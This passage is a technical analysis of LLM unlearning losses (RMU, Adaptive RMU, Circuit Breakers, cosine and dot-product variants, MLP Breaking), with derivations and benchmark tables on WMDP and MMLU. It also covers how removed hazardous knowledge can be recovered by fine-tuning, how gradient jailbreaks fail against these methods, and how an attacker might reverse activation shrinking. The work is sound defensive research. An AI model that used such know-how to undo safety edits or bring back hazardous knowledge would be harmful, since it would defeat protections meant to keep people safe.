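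The paper also argues that a larger c makes the scores more random, because the variance of cu is c² times that of u. This is less convincing, since RMU draws u once and keeps it fixed, so u does not vary between tokens. A given error ε also changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, so after normalisation a larger c should, if anything, make the later layers' inputs more uniform.

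The same assumption explains why RMU models resist automated jailbreaks that use gradients to find a prompt. If h barely depends on the prompt, the gradient with respect to the prompt is close to zero and gives the attacker little guidance. This makes the knowledge harder to extract, but it may still be in the model. Li and colleagues suspected that RMU obscures knowledge more than it removes it, and they and later researchers found that much of it could be recovered.

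### How large the target has to be

*Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), a competition entry that applied Adaptive RMU to OLMo models, describes the forget loss as increasing the norm of activations in a fixed random direction. That description is correct only for activations shorter than c. A longer activation has to shrink to reach the target, but Dang and colleagues found that it does not do so in practice.

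They kept c at 6.5 and ran RMU on Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31. It worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, the norms of the forget-set activations started below 6.5 and rose steeply toward it during training. In the later layers, the norms started above 6.5 and stayed about the same, so the forget loss never converged.

The loss has its minimum at cu however long the activation is, so the formula allows a long activation to shrink. A likely explanation is that the trained layers can only add to what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. Suppose they learn only to add cu on all forget text, and h0 is at a right angle to u. The loss then falls from |h0|² + c² to |h0|². If |h0| is half of c, this removes 80% of the loss. If |h0| is twice c, it removes only 20% and lengthens the activation by 12%. To reduce the loss further, the layers would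 have to cancel h0, which differs from token to token.

Dang and colleagues also looked at how depth affects the disturbance a given vector causes. They took the average forget-set activation h at a layer, added a fixed noise vector ξ and computed

Φ = |g(h + ξ) − g(h)|² / |g(h)|²,

with g now the layers up to the one where they measured the change. This *noise sensitivity* fell with depth in Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Early layers should therefore need a smaller c and later ones a larger c (the paper prints "larger c" for both, apparently by mistake). Part of the decline probably comes from the lengthening of the stream, since a fixed noise vector is small compared with a long activation. The unlearned Zephyr model fits this explanation. After RMU at layer 7, where it inflates the norm, noise added at that layer has very little effect on layer 8.

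Raising c also brings the activations more closely into line with u. Dang and colleagues measured cos(h, u) on the forget sets and found that it moved toward 1 as c increased. They derive this by replacing the later layers with the matrix J and solving for the c that minimises

|J(cu + ε) − Jĥ|² / |Jĥ|²,

where ĥ is the average forget-set activation. The solution grows with the cosine between Ju and J(ĥ − ε). It is hard to know what to make of this. If ĥ comes from the original model, the formula picks the c that changes the later layers least, whereas unlearning is supposed to change them. Simply adding cu to an h0 at a right angle gives the measured trend with less effort, since the cosine is then c/√(c² + |h0|²). It equals 0.45 when c is half of |h0| and 0.89 when c is twice |h0|.

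In the same experiments, a larger c lowered WMDP accuracy faster and further, but it also caused a significant drop on MMLU. One probable reason is that the forget loss has a gradient at each activation proportional in size to |h − cu|, which grows with c, while Dang and colleagues held the retain weight α at 1200. Raising c alone therefore gives less relative weight to preserving other behaviour.

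The layer sweep is good evidence that a value of c that suits one layer can be far too small at another. It does not prove that RMU cannot work beyond layer 10, because Dang and colleagues did not retune c for each layer. Li and colleagues had already used RMU successfully at layer 15 of Yi-34B with c = 300.

### Adaptive RMU

Dang and colleagues' remedy is to make the target length depend on the activation. Adaptive RMU replaces cu with β|h0|u, where h0 comes from the frozen original model on the same forget text:

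L_forget = average of |h − β|h0|u|².

With β above 1, the target is longer than the original activation at every layer. They tried β = 2, 3, 5 and 10 and report results for 5. A researcher still has to choose β by hand, but no longer has to search for a new c at every layer. Finding |h0| takes little compute, because the original model's norms can be stored when first needed.

The table shows accuracy for Zephyr-7B, with both versions of RMU trained at layer 7. LLMU, SCRUB and SSD are older methods that set no target for activations. Dang and colleagues took the scores for these three methods from the WMDP paper.

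| Method | MMLU | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 63.7% | 43.5% |
| LLMU | 44.7% | 59.5% | 39.5% |
| SCRUB | 51.2% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| SSD | 40.7% | 50.2% | 35.0% |
| RMU | 56.8% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Adaptive RMU | 55.0% | 23.7% | 26.5% |

Both versions of RMU are clearly better than the older methods, which removed less knowledge and did more damage. The case for Adaptive RMU over RMU is weaker at this layer. Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy by another 5.1 points, but guessing gives 25%, so only 3.8 of those points could reflect further forgetting. It also increased the drop in MMLU accuracy from 1.3 points to 3.1. Because the two runs disrupted the model by different amounts, RMU with a somewhat larger c might have produced the same result.

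The advantage is larger across layers. Compared with RMU at c = 6.5, Adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy by a further 13.1% on average at layers 3 to 10 and by 15.6% at layers 11 to 31. But results on three other models are uneven. Each cell below gives accuracy on WMDP biology, then on MMLU.

| Trained layer | Yi-6B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% / 60.0% | 71.2% / 62.0% | 67.3% / 58.7% |
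| 7 | 26.1% / 56.5% | 29.3% / 60.0% | 26.3% / 55.7% |
| 8 | 63.3% / 59.9% | 33.7% / 60.1% | 24.5% / 47.3% |
| 11 | 27.4% / 48.1% | 64.9% / 61.3% | 27.6% / 35.1% |
| 15 | 27.2% / 47.7% | 44.4% / 60.9% | 25.4% / 44.9% |
| 21 | 41.0% / 59.3% | 33.7% / 60.8% | 42.0% / 58.1% |
| 28 | 42.5% / 59.4% | 69.9% / 61.9% | 66.3% / 58.7% |

Layer 7 works in all three models. At layer 8, the method has almost no effect on Yi-6B but lowers Mistral-7B's MMLU accuracy by 11 points. At layer 11, it barely affects Llama-3-8B but lowers Mistral-7B's MMLU accuracy by nearly 25 points. At layer 28, it has little effect on Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B.

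All these runs used a target five times the original length, so the failures cannot be explained by a target that is too short. Very late layers plausibly fail because few layers remain for the junk vector to disrupt. That would not explain why layer 8 of Yi-6B fails while layers 7 and 9 succeed. Such an isolated failure looks more like the result of unstable training than a property of the layer.

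Adaptive RMU also did a lot of damage when the topic to be removed was closer to the knowledge worth keeping. Dang and colleagues used it to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B, and tested the model on MMLU questions in those subjects. At layer 7, accuracy on these questions fell to between 23.8% and 27.0%, close to guessing, but accuracy on the rest of MMLU also fell, from 58.9% to 39.4%. Li and colleagues had seen milder damage with RMU. Removing law lowered accuracy on jurisprudence from 71.3% to 37.0%, although accuracy on MMLU as a whole fell by only about four points.

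### Results on newer models

The 2024 results looked strong mainly on Zephyr-7B and its contemporaries. Two years later, Atil and colleagues ran both methods on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each model from 0 to 1 by multiplying the share of WMDP knowledge it had lost by the share of MMLU performance it had left, both corrected for guessing. An unedited model scores about 0.3 because it already gets some WMDP questions wrong. A model that kept 65% accuracy on MMLU and lost all its WMDP knowledge would score about 0.53.

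RMU raised the score of Mistral-7B from 0.28 to 0.40, but changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B by at most 0.01. Adaptive RMU raised Llama-3.1-8B from 0.29 to 0.32 and barely changed the scores of Qwen and Olmo. On Mistral-7B it scored 0.00. A model gets that score only if it answers every WMDP question correctly or does no better than guessing on MMLU, so Adaptive RMU must have destroyed Mistral's general knowledge.

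These results conflict with those of Dang and colleagues, who kept Mistral-7B at 55.7% on MMLU and removed most of the biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of layer could explain much of the difference, because the outcome changed sharply from one layer to the next in the earlier experiments. This sensitivity is a serious drawback when unlearning a new model, since success on one model gives little indication of which settings will work on another.

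Atil and colleagues suspect that squared distance is a poor fit for the task because it penalises differences in length when only direction matters, and they replace it with cosine similarity.

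## Cosine similarity as a forgetting objective

A forget loss can use cosine similarity in two ways. Atil and colleagues pull activations toward a random direction, as RMU does, but unlike RMU they don't require the activations to have a particular length. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, had earlier pushed each activation away from its direction in the original model, without setting a target. The two losses have gradients of the same form but favor different changes to the activations.

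### Pushing activations away from their original direction

Zou and colleagues designed Circuit Breakers to stop chat models from completing harmful answers, and other researchers have since used it for unlearning. For each token of harmful text, the forget loss is

L_forget = ReLU(cos(h, h0)),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The loss is 1 while the activation keeps its original direction and 0 once it has turned by 90° or more. Without ReLU, training would continue toward a cosine of −1. The activation would then point exactly opposite to h0, and a reversed vector carries the same information as the original.

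The idea grew out of RMU. Zou and colleagues found that RMU's target length needed extensive tuning, so they tried scaling both the activation and the random target to length 1 before measuring the distance between them. They then dropped the random target. They reasoned that to make the activation useless to the process that produces harmful answers, they could simply train it to be at a right angle to the activation that this process relies on.

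Training takes 150 steps. At each step they run harmful and harmless text through the frozen original and the edited model, and compare activations at layers 10 and 20. The retain loss is the distance |h − h0| on the harmless text. They leave the original weights alone and train LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the existing ones, in layers 0 to 20. The balance between the two terms shifts over the run. At step t of T, the total loss is

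L = α(1 − t/2T) · L_forget + α(t/2T) · L_retain,

with α = 5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 10 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The forget term starts with almost all the weight, and by the end the two terms weigh the same.

### The gradient of the cosine

Let θ be the angle between h and h0. Differentiating cos(h, h0) with respect to h gives

gradient = (1/|h|) · (h0/|h0| − cos θ · h/|h|).

The second bracket is the original direction minus its component along h. It is perpendicular to h and has length sin θ, so the whole gradient has length sin θ / |h|. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers, 2024) proves this for a loss that raises the cosine between two vectors, and a loss that lowers the cosine has the same gradient with the opposite sign.

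For h0 = (3, 4) and h = (4, 3), the gradient is (−0.034, 0.045). It is orthogonal to h and has length 0.28/5 = 0.056. If h were twice as long, at (8, 6), the gradient would be half as long. A step of the same length would also turn the longer vector less, because the vector has to move further for each degree. With a learning rate of 50, chosen to make the effect visible, one step turns (4, 3) by 29° and (8, 6) by 8°. As the steps get smaller, the ratio of the two angles approaches four.

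Longer activations therefore turn much more slowly. In Llama and Qwen models, the first token's activation can have a far larger norm than the others, so a cosine loss would hardly turn it. The gradient also shrinks for any activation that training has lengthened.

At the start of training, the edited model is identical to the original, so h = h0, θ = 0 and sin θ = 0. The cosine is at its maximum, where the gradient is exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic the forget loss would never change the model. In practice, rounding errors probably make h and h0 differ slightly, and many optimisers rescale gradients, so even a tiny gradient can produce a step of ordinary size.

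Once the angle θ between h and h0 is slightly above zero, each step with learning rate η multiplies it by about 1 + η/|h|², so it grows exponentially at first. If gradient descent could move h directly, h would stay in the plane that contains h0 and the first small deviation. The loss therefore amplifies whichever deviation came first and doesn't determine where the activation ends up, since any of the thousands of directions at right angles to h0 would lower the loss equally well.

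### Why finite steps lengthen an activation

If h could turn continuously along the negative gradient, its length would stay the same. It would always move at a right angle to itself, like a point on a circle. A real step is a short straight line, which leaves the circle. By Pythagoras,

|h_new|² = |h|² + η² sin²θ / |h|².

The last term is never negative, so a step can lengthen the activation but not shorten it. In the example, the step from (4, 3) to (5.68, 0.76) lowers the cosine from 0.96 to 0.70 and raises the length from 5 to 5.73. Draganov and colleagues point out that this is a problem, because a cosine loss works best on short vectors but makes them longer.

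They also measured the growth, though in image models that learn from unlabelled pictures by giving two altered copies of the same picture similar vectors. Three such models trained on the CIFAR-10 image set without weight decay ended with average vector lengths of 16.4, 31.4 and 30.1. With moderate weight decay, the lengths were between 0.4 and 0.9, and the accuracy of a simple classifier using the vectors rose from 75.3% to 81.3% in one model and from 47.9% to 73.3% in another. Weight decay can help for other reasons too, but in a simulation on random vectors, greater length alone slowed convergence about a hundredfold.

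These models trained from scratch for many epochs, whereas Circuit Breakers needs to turn an activation by 90° in 150 steps. If that turn were split into equal steps, the activation's norm would grow by 54% in total with three steps, 13% with ten, and only 0.8% with 150. Real steps are uneven, but the finite-step effect seems far too small to explain a large jump in norm unless most of the turning happens in a few steps.

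The continuous and stepwise results also assume that training can move h freely. In a language model, training changes the weights instead, and each weight affects many tokens. The resulting change to an activation need not be perpendicular to it, so the formula neither guarantees nor limits growth in the activation's norm.

### Lowering the cosine without removing anything

A more likely source of large norms is that an edit can lower the cosine just by adding to the activation. If the added vector r is at a right angle to h0, then

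cos(h0 + r, h0) = |h0| / √(|h0|² + |r|²).

The table gives the result for an original activation of length 10.

| Length of added vector | Length of h | Cosine with h0 | Dot product with h0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 100 |
| 30 | 31.6 | 0.32 | 100 |
| 100 | 100.5 | 0.10 | 100 |

The sum in every row still contains all of h0, yet the loss falls by 90% from the top of the table to the bottom. It would keep falling if the added vector grew further, because the cosine would never reach exactly zero. Each extra unit of length has less effect as the vector grows, lowering the cosine by about 0.035 when |r| is 10 but by only 0.001 when |r| is 100.

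A suitable r is easy to find because almost any vector unrelated to h0 is close enough to perpendicular. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3-8B.

Adding a long vector is a poor way to lower the cosine for a single activation. Rotating h by 90° at constant length moves it only 14.1 and brings the loss to zero, while adding a vector of length 100 moves it seven times as far and leaves a loss of 0.10. But the addition may be easier to learn, because one fixed vector lowers the cosine on all the forget text at once, whereas the rotation requires removing h0, which differs from token to token. The retain loss does little to prevent the addition, since it penalises changes only on the retain text.

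Sondej and Yang raise this objection to the cosine, noting that adding a large random direction can lower it and be disruptive. They also observed that methods driven by cosine similarity tend to increase activation norms. They instead use the dot product, which stays at 100 throughout the table.

After normalisation, an added vector of length 30 cuts the signal from h0 to about a third, so the model may fail to use the knowledge even though it is still there. Someone could restore its use by fine-tuning the model to stop adding the vector, which seems easier than teaching it the facts again.

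The loss can be exactly zero while the activations keep all their information. Suppose two tokens have original activations (3, 4, 0, 0) and (4, 3, 0, 0), and the edited model turns them into (0, 0, 3, 4) and (0, 0, 4, 3). Each is now at a right angle to its original and has the same length, so Circuit Breakers' loss is zero for both. The two activations still have a cosine of 0.96 with each other, and every difference between them is preserved. Later layers that use only the first two entries would get zeros, but they could learn to use the last two. Whether training ever produces such a clean transfer is an open question, but the loss doesn't penalize it.

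### What happened to the norms in trained models

The direct evidence on Circuit Breakers comes from a few prompts. Zou and colleagues prefilled the start of a harmful answer, then plotted the norms of the model's activations and their cosine similarity to the original model's activations, token by token. Little changed at layer 5, but from layer 10 onward both measures shifted sharply in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B while the models were still processing the prefilled text. The loss does not control norms, but Zou and colleagues report that they "often dramatically increase".

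They present this in plots without numerical values, and the plots do not all show the same pattern. With one supplied opening, norms rose clearly at layer 20 in both models but not significantly at layer 10, although the loss acts on both layers. So the method can take effect at a layer without making its activations much longer, as in the ideal rotation. The growth at layer 20 might come partly from the trained layers between 10 and 20.

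Another case is harder to explain with the perpendicular vector. When Zou and colleagues disguised the spelling of a key word in the supplied opening, Mistral began to continue the answer before the method took effect. Norms in the later layers then rose sharply, but the cosines fell only slightly. If a perpendicular vector had only doubled an activation's length, the cosine would have dropped to 0.5. Some of the extra length may therefore have been along h0, which the cosine loss does not reward.

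The measurements confirm that norms can grow a lot under this loss, and the algebra shows one way this growth lowers the loss. They don't establish that the loss caused all of the growth. Showing that would require comparing it with another loss in the same setup, as Sondej and Yang did with the cosine and the dot product.

Zou and colleagues suggest monitoring activations for this sudden growth, stopping the model when it appears, and telling the user that the request seems harmful. Without this step, the model tends to break off its response and produce meaningless text.

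### How well the push works

Zou and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers in ten settings, ranging from plain harmful requests to attacks that manipulate activations directly. The average share of harmful requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and for Mistral-7B-Instruct it fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. MMLU accuracy dropped by 0.6 points in Llama and 0.2 in Mistral. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, dropped slightly more, by 1.8 points in Llama and 2.2 in Mistral. Llama also refused 6.2% of ordinary requests, up from 2.2%.

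None of the nine attacks fine-tunes the model, so these results don't show whether the harmful knowledge is still in the weights. They show that it is hard to elicit with prompts, which we would also expect if the model were masking h0 by adding a large vector to it.

Zou and colleagues also tried other forget losses. On Llama-3-8B, the cosine loss reduced average compliance across six attacks to 2.5%, while RMU's loss failed to converge. RMU's target may have been too short relative to the activations at layer 20, since RMU had similar trouble in later layers in other experiments.

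A third option drew a new random target vector at every step. It reached 9.7% when the vectors had positive entries, but training failed when the entries were centred on zero. The difference is probably geometric. Random vectors with positive entries point in broadly similar directions, so the loss pulls in a similar direction at each step. Vectors with entries centred on zero are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the pulls have no consistent direction on average.

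On Mistral-7B, RMU's loss did converge, and it lowered compliance to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss. But it also lowered the score on MT-Bench, which rates conversation from 1 to 10, by more. The unedited model scored 7.6, and the score fell to 7.1 with RMU's loss and 7.5 with the cosine loss. It is unclear which loss is better on Mistral, because a stronger setting of the cosine loss might have given the same compliance and MT-Bench score as RMU's.

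The Llama comparison is more favourable to the cosine loss, which beat the positive random targets at the same MT-Bench score of 8.0. Adding training examples that bypass the model's refusals also lowered compliance from 5.8% to 2.5%.

When Sondej and Yang used Circuit Breakers to remove cybersecurity facts from Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP accuracy fell and then abruptly recovered during the same run, because the retain term undid the forgetting. Their explanation is that the method damages general representations that the retain text also depends on, so training on that text repairs them. The factor 1/|h| weakens the forget gradient when activations grow, but this seems unlikely to explain the recovery, because Sondej and Yang rescale their unlearning updates to a fixed size, which would cancel any overall weakening.

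### Pulling activations toward a random direction

Atil and colleagues start from RMU and replace the squared distance to cu with a cosine. For each forget-set token, the loss is

1 − cos(h, cu).

The length c no longer matters, because it appears in both halves of the fraction:

cos(h, cu) = c(h · u) / (c |h| |u|) = cos(h, u).

They apply the same reasoning to the retain text, where they expect a cosine objective to tolerate harmless changes in the length of activation vectors during fine-tuning. They add that earlier work in computer vision found Euclidean distance a poor match for tasks that depend on angles.

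*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) proves that 1 minus the cosine of two unit-length vectors is exactly half their squared Euclidean distance. If RMU first scaled its activations and its target to length 1, its loss would therefore match the cosine loss apart from a factor of two. The two losses differ only in how they treat length. Bouhsine describes choosing a measure as committing to a geometry, and choosing the cosine means committing to the view that only direction matters.

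Language models fit that view only in part, since a longer residual stream dilutes everything that later layers add.

RMU's loss is the sum of a length term, (|h| − c)², and a direction term, 2c|h| (1 − cos(h, u)). Atil and colleagues keep only 1 − cos(h, u). Without the length term, the loss no longer penalizes lengths above c, so growth along u never raises it. If h0 has length 10 and is perpendicular to u, adding 10, 30 or 100 along u gives a cosine with u of 0.71, 0.95 or 0.995. This loss therefore also rewards long additions, with no upper limit on their length. Atil and colleagues do not report activation norms, so it is unclear how much their models' activations grew.

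They also drop the factor 2c|h|, which changes the size of the gradient. The part of RMU's gradient that turns an activation has length 2c sin θ, where θ is now the angle between h and u. The cosine gradient has length sin θ / |h|. With c = 6.5 and |h| = 5, the turning part of RMU's gradient is 65 times as large as the cosine gradient. The retain loss also becomes a cosine and changes scale, so a retain weight that suits RMU may not suit the new pair of losses.

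The gradient of this pull doesn't vanish at the start, because a random direction is usually at a wide angle to h, where sin θ is close to 1. The push in Circuit Breakers starts from an angle of zero, where sin θ is 0. If the loss for the pull reached zero, every forget-set token would point along u, and after normalisation the next layer would receive the same input for all of them. The transfer from (3, 4, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 3, 4) would not satisfy this loss, since the two tokens would still point in different directions. In theory, the pull toward u therefore erases more at the chosen layer than the push away from h0.

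### A retain weight that the training run chooses

Atil and colleagues also changed how the retain weight α is set. They found that the best value differed a lot between models and datasets, so they chose it with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm. It tries out values of α and shifts toward those that give a lower total loss, L_forget + α · L_retain.

Taken literally, that criterion could push the retain weight α down and leave general knowledge unprotected. The retain loss is never negative, so a smaller α lowers the total loss immediately, even if the model hasn't improved. A larger α can lower the total only through its effect on later steps.

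It evidently does not always happen. In the toxicity experiments, which used the same learning procedure with a different forget loss, the weight ended at 43 for Llama-3.1-8B and 5.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Atil and colleagues do not report separate final weights for the hazardous-knowledge runs.

### The S-unlearning score

Atil and colleagues call their combined score for forgetting and retained ability *S-unlearning*. Writing W for accuracy on WMDP and R for accuracy on MMLU, both as fractions, it is

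S = [1 − (W − 0.25)/0.75] × [(R − 0.25)/0.75].

Each bracket is limited to between 0 and 1. Before unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scores about 60% on WMDP and 65.1% on MMLU. The first bracket is then 1 − 0.35/0.75 = 0.53 and the second is 0.401/0.75 = 0.53. This gives S ≈ 0.29, which matches the score Atil and colleagues report for the unedited model.

The table shows their results on hazardous knowledge.

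| Model | Unedited | RMU | Adaptive RMU | Cosine with learned weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

On Mistral, the cosine method scored 0.43, a small improvement on RMU's 0.40. Neither bracket can exceed 1, so a score of 0.43 means the model kept at least 57% accuracy on MMLU. If the unedited model scored 58.7%, as Mistral-7B did in Dang and colleagues' experiments, the highest possible score without improving on MMLU would be 0.45. The cosine method would then have removed nearly all of the WMDP knowledge with very little loss of MMLU accuracy.

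The cosine method made a modest gain on Olmo and Qwen. For a model that keeps 65% on MMLU, a gain of 0.03 corresponds to about four points of WMDP accuracy. Atil and colleagues report no error bars for the scores, so a difference of that size on Qwen is hard to trust.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the method failed completely, with a score of 0.00. Atil and colleagues note this exception but do not explain it. As with Adaptive RMU on Mistral, the score implies that MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, so the model lost its general knowledge. The score does not show whether the model also lost its hazardous knowledge, because it is a product and is zero whenever one factor is zero.

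This collapse could have come from a retain weight that fell too low, unchecked growth along u, or a learning rate that was too high for this model. Mistral also collapsed in the same experiments under Adaptive RMU, which uses a squared distance, so the cosine may not be the cause.

The score can also rise when an edit damages general knowledge. A model that dropped from 65% to 50% on MMLU and to 25% on WMDP would score 0.33, higher than the unedited Llama's 0.29. Atil and colleagues do not hold disruption fixed across methods. They also do not run a relearning test, so the scores measure how much hazardous knowledge a model still shows, not how much remains in its weights.

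They also change RMU's forget loss, retain loss and method of setting α without testing any of these changes separately. Running RMU with a learned weight, and the cosine losses with a fixed one, would show whether the gains on three models and the collapse on the fourth come from the cosine or from α. Without those runs, the experiment supports the combination on Mistral and perhaps Olmo, but provides little evidence about cosine similarity itself. Zou and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3-8B is more informative about cosine similarity because it swapped only the forget loss, though it measured compliance with harmful requests and not the loss of facts.

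## Dot products and norm penalties as forgetting objectives

Sondej and Yang replaced the cosine in Circuit Breakers with a dot product to avoid rewarding long additions at a right angle to h0. They also moved the loss from the residual stream to the outputs of individual MLP layers and called the result MLP Breaking.

They had first tried losses on the model's final scores. The best of these lowered the score of the correct next token until it reached zero. This made the model much less likely to produce the harmful answer, but it could still pick out that answer in a multiple-choice question. Losses on intermediate activations removed both abilities.

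### The MLP Breaking loss

Let h now be an MLP output on forget text, h0 the same output in the original model, and N the average norm of the original MLP outputs. For each token, the loss is

L_forget = ReLU(h · h0) / N².

The loss skips the start-of-text marker because every text begins with it, so breaking its activation would disrupt harmless text too.

Any output h can be written as s·h0 + r, where h0 is the original output and r is orthogonal to h0. The dot product of h and h0 is s|h0|², so r does not affect the loss. For a token whose original output has the average norm, the loss is s, the share of h0 that is left, or zero if s is negative.

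The table continues the example with |h0| = 10 and takes N = 10. The first coordinate of h runs along h0.

| Change | h | Norm of h | Clipped cosine | MLP Breaking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 0) | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add a long perpendicular vector | (10, 100) | 100.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Shrink to half | (5, 0) | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Shrink to a tenth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Rotate by 90° | (0, 10) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
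| Reverse | (−10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The cosine rewards the long addition and ignores shrinking, while MLP Breaking does the opposite.

As long as the dot product is positive, the gradient with respect to h is h0/N². It doesn't depend on h, so gradient descent pushes h in the direction opposite h0 equally strongly at every step. In the example, the gradient has length 0.1, so with a learning rate of 20 the first coordinate falls by 2 per step, reaching 0 from 10 in five steps, after which the gradient is zero. The cosine gradient is zero at the start and weakens as the activation gets longer.

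Any perpendicular part of h stays the same, so (10, 3) would end at (0, 3). If training could move h directly, every step would shorten h, except perhaps a last step that overshot zero. Real training changes weights that many tokens share, so norms may still grow, but growth by itself no longer lowers the loss.

The dot product also does not prevent damage caused by shared weights. Suppose the last matrix of the MLP is W and its input for a forget-set token is k, so that h = Wk. One step on this token subtracts (η/N²) h0kᵀ from W, where η is the learning rate. For another token with input k′, the output then changes by −(η/N²)(k · k′)h0. The step therefore also pushes the output for any token that activates similar neurons in the direction of −h0, even in harmless text. CIR, the filtering method that Sondej and Yang combine with this loss, aims to limit such damage.

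### Why the loss needs the clip and the division

Without ReLU, the dot-product loss would have no minimum, whereas an unclipped cosine could go no lower than −1. The constant gradient would push (10, 0) past zero to (−10, 0) and on to (−100, 0), where the loss is −10. This would encourage the norm inflation that Sondej and Yang wanted to avoid, but in the direction opposite to h0.

The clip also prevents a negative loss on one token from cancelling out positive losses on others. If one token had a loss of −5 and five others each had a loss of 1, the average without the clip would be zero, even though five of the six outputs were intact. With the clip, the average is 0.83.

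*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026), a later method, replaces the dot product with negated cross-entropy, which also has no lower limit and rewards making the forget text ever less likely. Its standard version makes a single update after one pass over the data, so the loss has little chance to diverge. Training over several passes was unstable until they switched to NPO, a loss whose gradient shrinks as the text becomes less likely than it was under the original model. They did not include MLP Breaking among their five baselines, so their results are little evidence of which forget loss is better.

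Dividing by N² keeps later layers, which have longer outputs, from dominating the total loss. At the start of training, h equals h0, so the dot product is the squared norm. Without the division, a layer with outputs of length 1 would start at a loss of 1, and a layer with outputs of length 10 would start at 100. With it, both start at about 1, and halving the output lowers the loss by about 0.5 in either layer.

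Equal losses don't give equal gradients, though. For these two layers, the gradients with respect to h have lengths 1 and 10 without the division, and 1 and 0.1 with it, so the division gives the larger gradient to the layer with shorter outputs. Dividing by N only once would make the gradients equal. The imbalance may matter little in practice if the trained layers are close together and have outputs of similar length.

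Sondej and Yang rescale each update to a fixed size, so dividing by N² would not affect the forget update if they trained only one layer. Tokens that reach zero drop out of the loss, but the rescaling keeps the update the same size, so it pushes the remaining tokens harder.

Xiao and colleagues divide each token's loss term by that token's own |h0|² instead of an average, so every term starts at 1. With the average, the term starts at 4 for a token whose original output is twice the usual length and at 0.25 for one with half the usual length, so the loss gives more weight to tokens with long outputs.

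### Shrinking as a shortcut

The main weakness of MLP Breaking is that a model can lower its loss by shrinking the whole activation. The gradient points this way at first, because training starts with h = h0, where moving against h0 means moving straight toward zero. An output scaled to a tenth of its length has a loss of only 0.10 but keeps its direction, so a classifier that ignores length could still detect everything it could before.

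A dot-product objective can be lowered by shrinking the activation. This would be a serious flaw on the residual stream, because normalisation would undo the shrinking before the next layer. Most models don't normalise MLP outputs before adding them to the residual stream, so shrinking one to a tenth cuts its contribution by 90%. The dot product therefore suits MLP outputs better than it suits the residual stream. Gemma 2 is an exception because it normalises MLP outputs too.

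Even where shrinking works, it is a crude way to forget because it weakens everything the layer writes for that token, including anything unrelated to the dangerous fact. It may also be easy to reverse, since an attacker would only need to scale the output back up. Like the cosine, the dot product can't detect information that has moved to other directions.

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, an earlier progress report on the same line of work, gives some reason to doubt that shrinking activations is enough. One method it tried was to allow only weight updates that made activations smaller, and this did not withstand fine-tuning. The method restricted updates and was not a loss, so it is only indirect evidence about MLP Breaking. The report also lists Circuit Breakers among the methods that failed this test, saying it "helps a bit" but was not robust.

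### Dot product, cosine and norm compared

In an appendix, Sondej and Yang compared three forget losses on Llama-3.1-8B: the clipped dot product, the clipped cosine, and the norm of the current activation, which training is meant to minimise. They used CIR with all three and measured activation norms at layer 6.

Minimising the norm is a useful comparison because it is close to minimising the dot product. Its gradient is h/|h|, which at the start of training points in the same direction as the dot product's gradient, h0/N². The directions differ only once h has a component orthogonal to h0. At h = (10, 3), with h0 along the first axis, minimising the norm shrinks both coordinates, while minimising the dot product changes only the first. If minimising the norm worked just as well, shrinking the activation could account for most of what MLP Breaking does. Worse results would suggest that it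 helps to let the model write something new in place of h0.

Sondej and Yang report that the dot product disrupted the model much less than the cosine for the same amount of unlearning. This result and the norm growth they saw under cosine losses support their objection to the cosine. The comparison is also more direct than the ones between whole methods.

The paper describes the difference as large but doesn't give a number, and it doesn't discuss how norm minimisation performed. It also doesn't mention repeated runs or a relearning test for these three losses. All the runs used CIR, so the cosine might compare better or worse without it.

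### Where the 40% gain comes from

Sondej and Yang say that acting on MLP outputs, before they join the residual stream, improves the trade-off between unlearning and disruption by 40%. Their evidence is a search over layers in Llama-3.1-8B. They used no retain training, stopped each run when disruption reached 0.5%, and then fine-tuned the model to recover the knowledge. The table shows accuracy on WMDP cybersecurity after this attack, so lower is better. Both rows use CIR.

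| Forget loss | Layers 0–6 | Layers 6–12 | Layers 12–18 | Layers 18–24 | Layers 24–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 51.0% | 43.7% | 52.3% | 52.9% | 51.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 47.4% | 37.4% | 44.5% | 48.2% | 41.0% |

Targeting layers 6 to 12 worked best for both losses. It also saves a lot of computation, because training only has to run the first 12 of the model's 32 layers.

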